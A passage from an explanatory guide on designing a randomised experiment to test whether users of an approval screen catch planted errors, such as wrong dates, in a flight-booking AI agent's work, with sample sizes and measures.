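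1. Choose the main measure in advance: whether the user catches the first wrong date and ends up with the right ticket. Using only the first one avoids the suspicion that later errors create.
2. Set a limit on the harm to correct bookings, such as a rise of no more than 5 points in the share that users fail to complete. Yan had set no such limit, so could not claim that the three approval designs were equivalent in completing necessary actions.
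3. Prepare several wrong dates and try them on people first. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the pilot had not revealed this. A result from one planted error might apply only to that error.
4. Assign people to the two screens at random. The calculation asks for 93 per group. Wallkotter and colleagues added 26% for people who failed attention checks, and the same margin here gives 118.
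5. Use simulated users beforehand to find broken buttons and confusing replies, but leave them out of the results.

Each person then supervises twelve bookings, most of them correct.

| Bookings | What is in them | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No error | Correct payments that users refuse or abandon, and time per approval |
| 2 | A wrong date, the first after at least five correct bookings | Errors caught and corrected |
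| 1 | A fare above the user's limit | Whether typing the date distracts people from the price |
| 1 | A long task with a wrong hotel night, handed back after an hour of unrelated work | Time to the first correct action, and whether the trip ends up right |

The long task matters because results from short tasks may not hold for larger jobs. *Looks Fine to Me* lists this as a limitation of its study. Anthropic's usage data, summarised in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that agents check in more often as tasks become more complex. An approval screen that works for a single payment might become tiresome during a longer job.

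Experienced users need their own groups because they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more. Drawing a separate conclusion about them requires another 93 people per group. Experience with agents is different from knowledge of the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. For flights, the test should therefore record how often people travel as well as how often they use an agent.

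The designer should log both the problems people encounter and the ones they correct, because a design can change one without changing the other, as in the experiment with four oversight strategies. Questions about confidence and workload can follow each booking as secondary measures.

If the new screen passes, the designer can release it to a random group of users and compare a sample of the tickets they approve with the dates they originally asked for. Wrong dates will be much rarer in real use than in the test, so the comparison will need thousands of bookings. The designer should repeat it when the model behind the agent changes.
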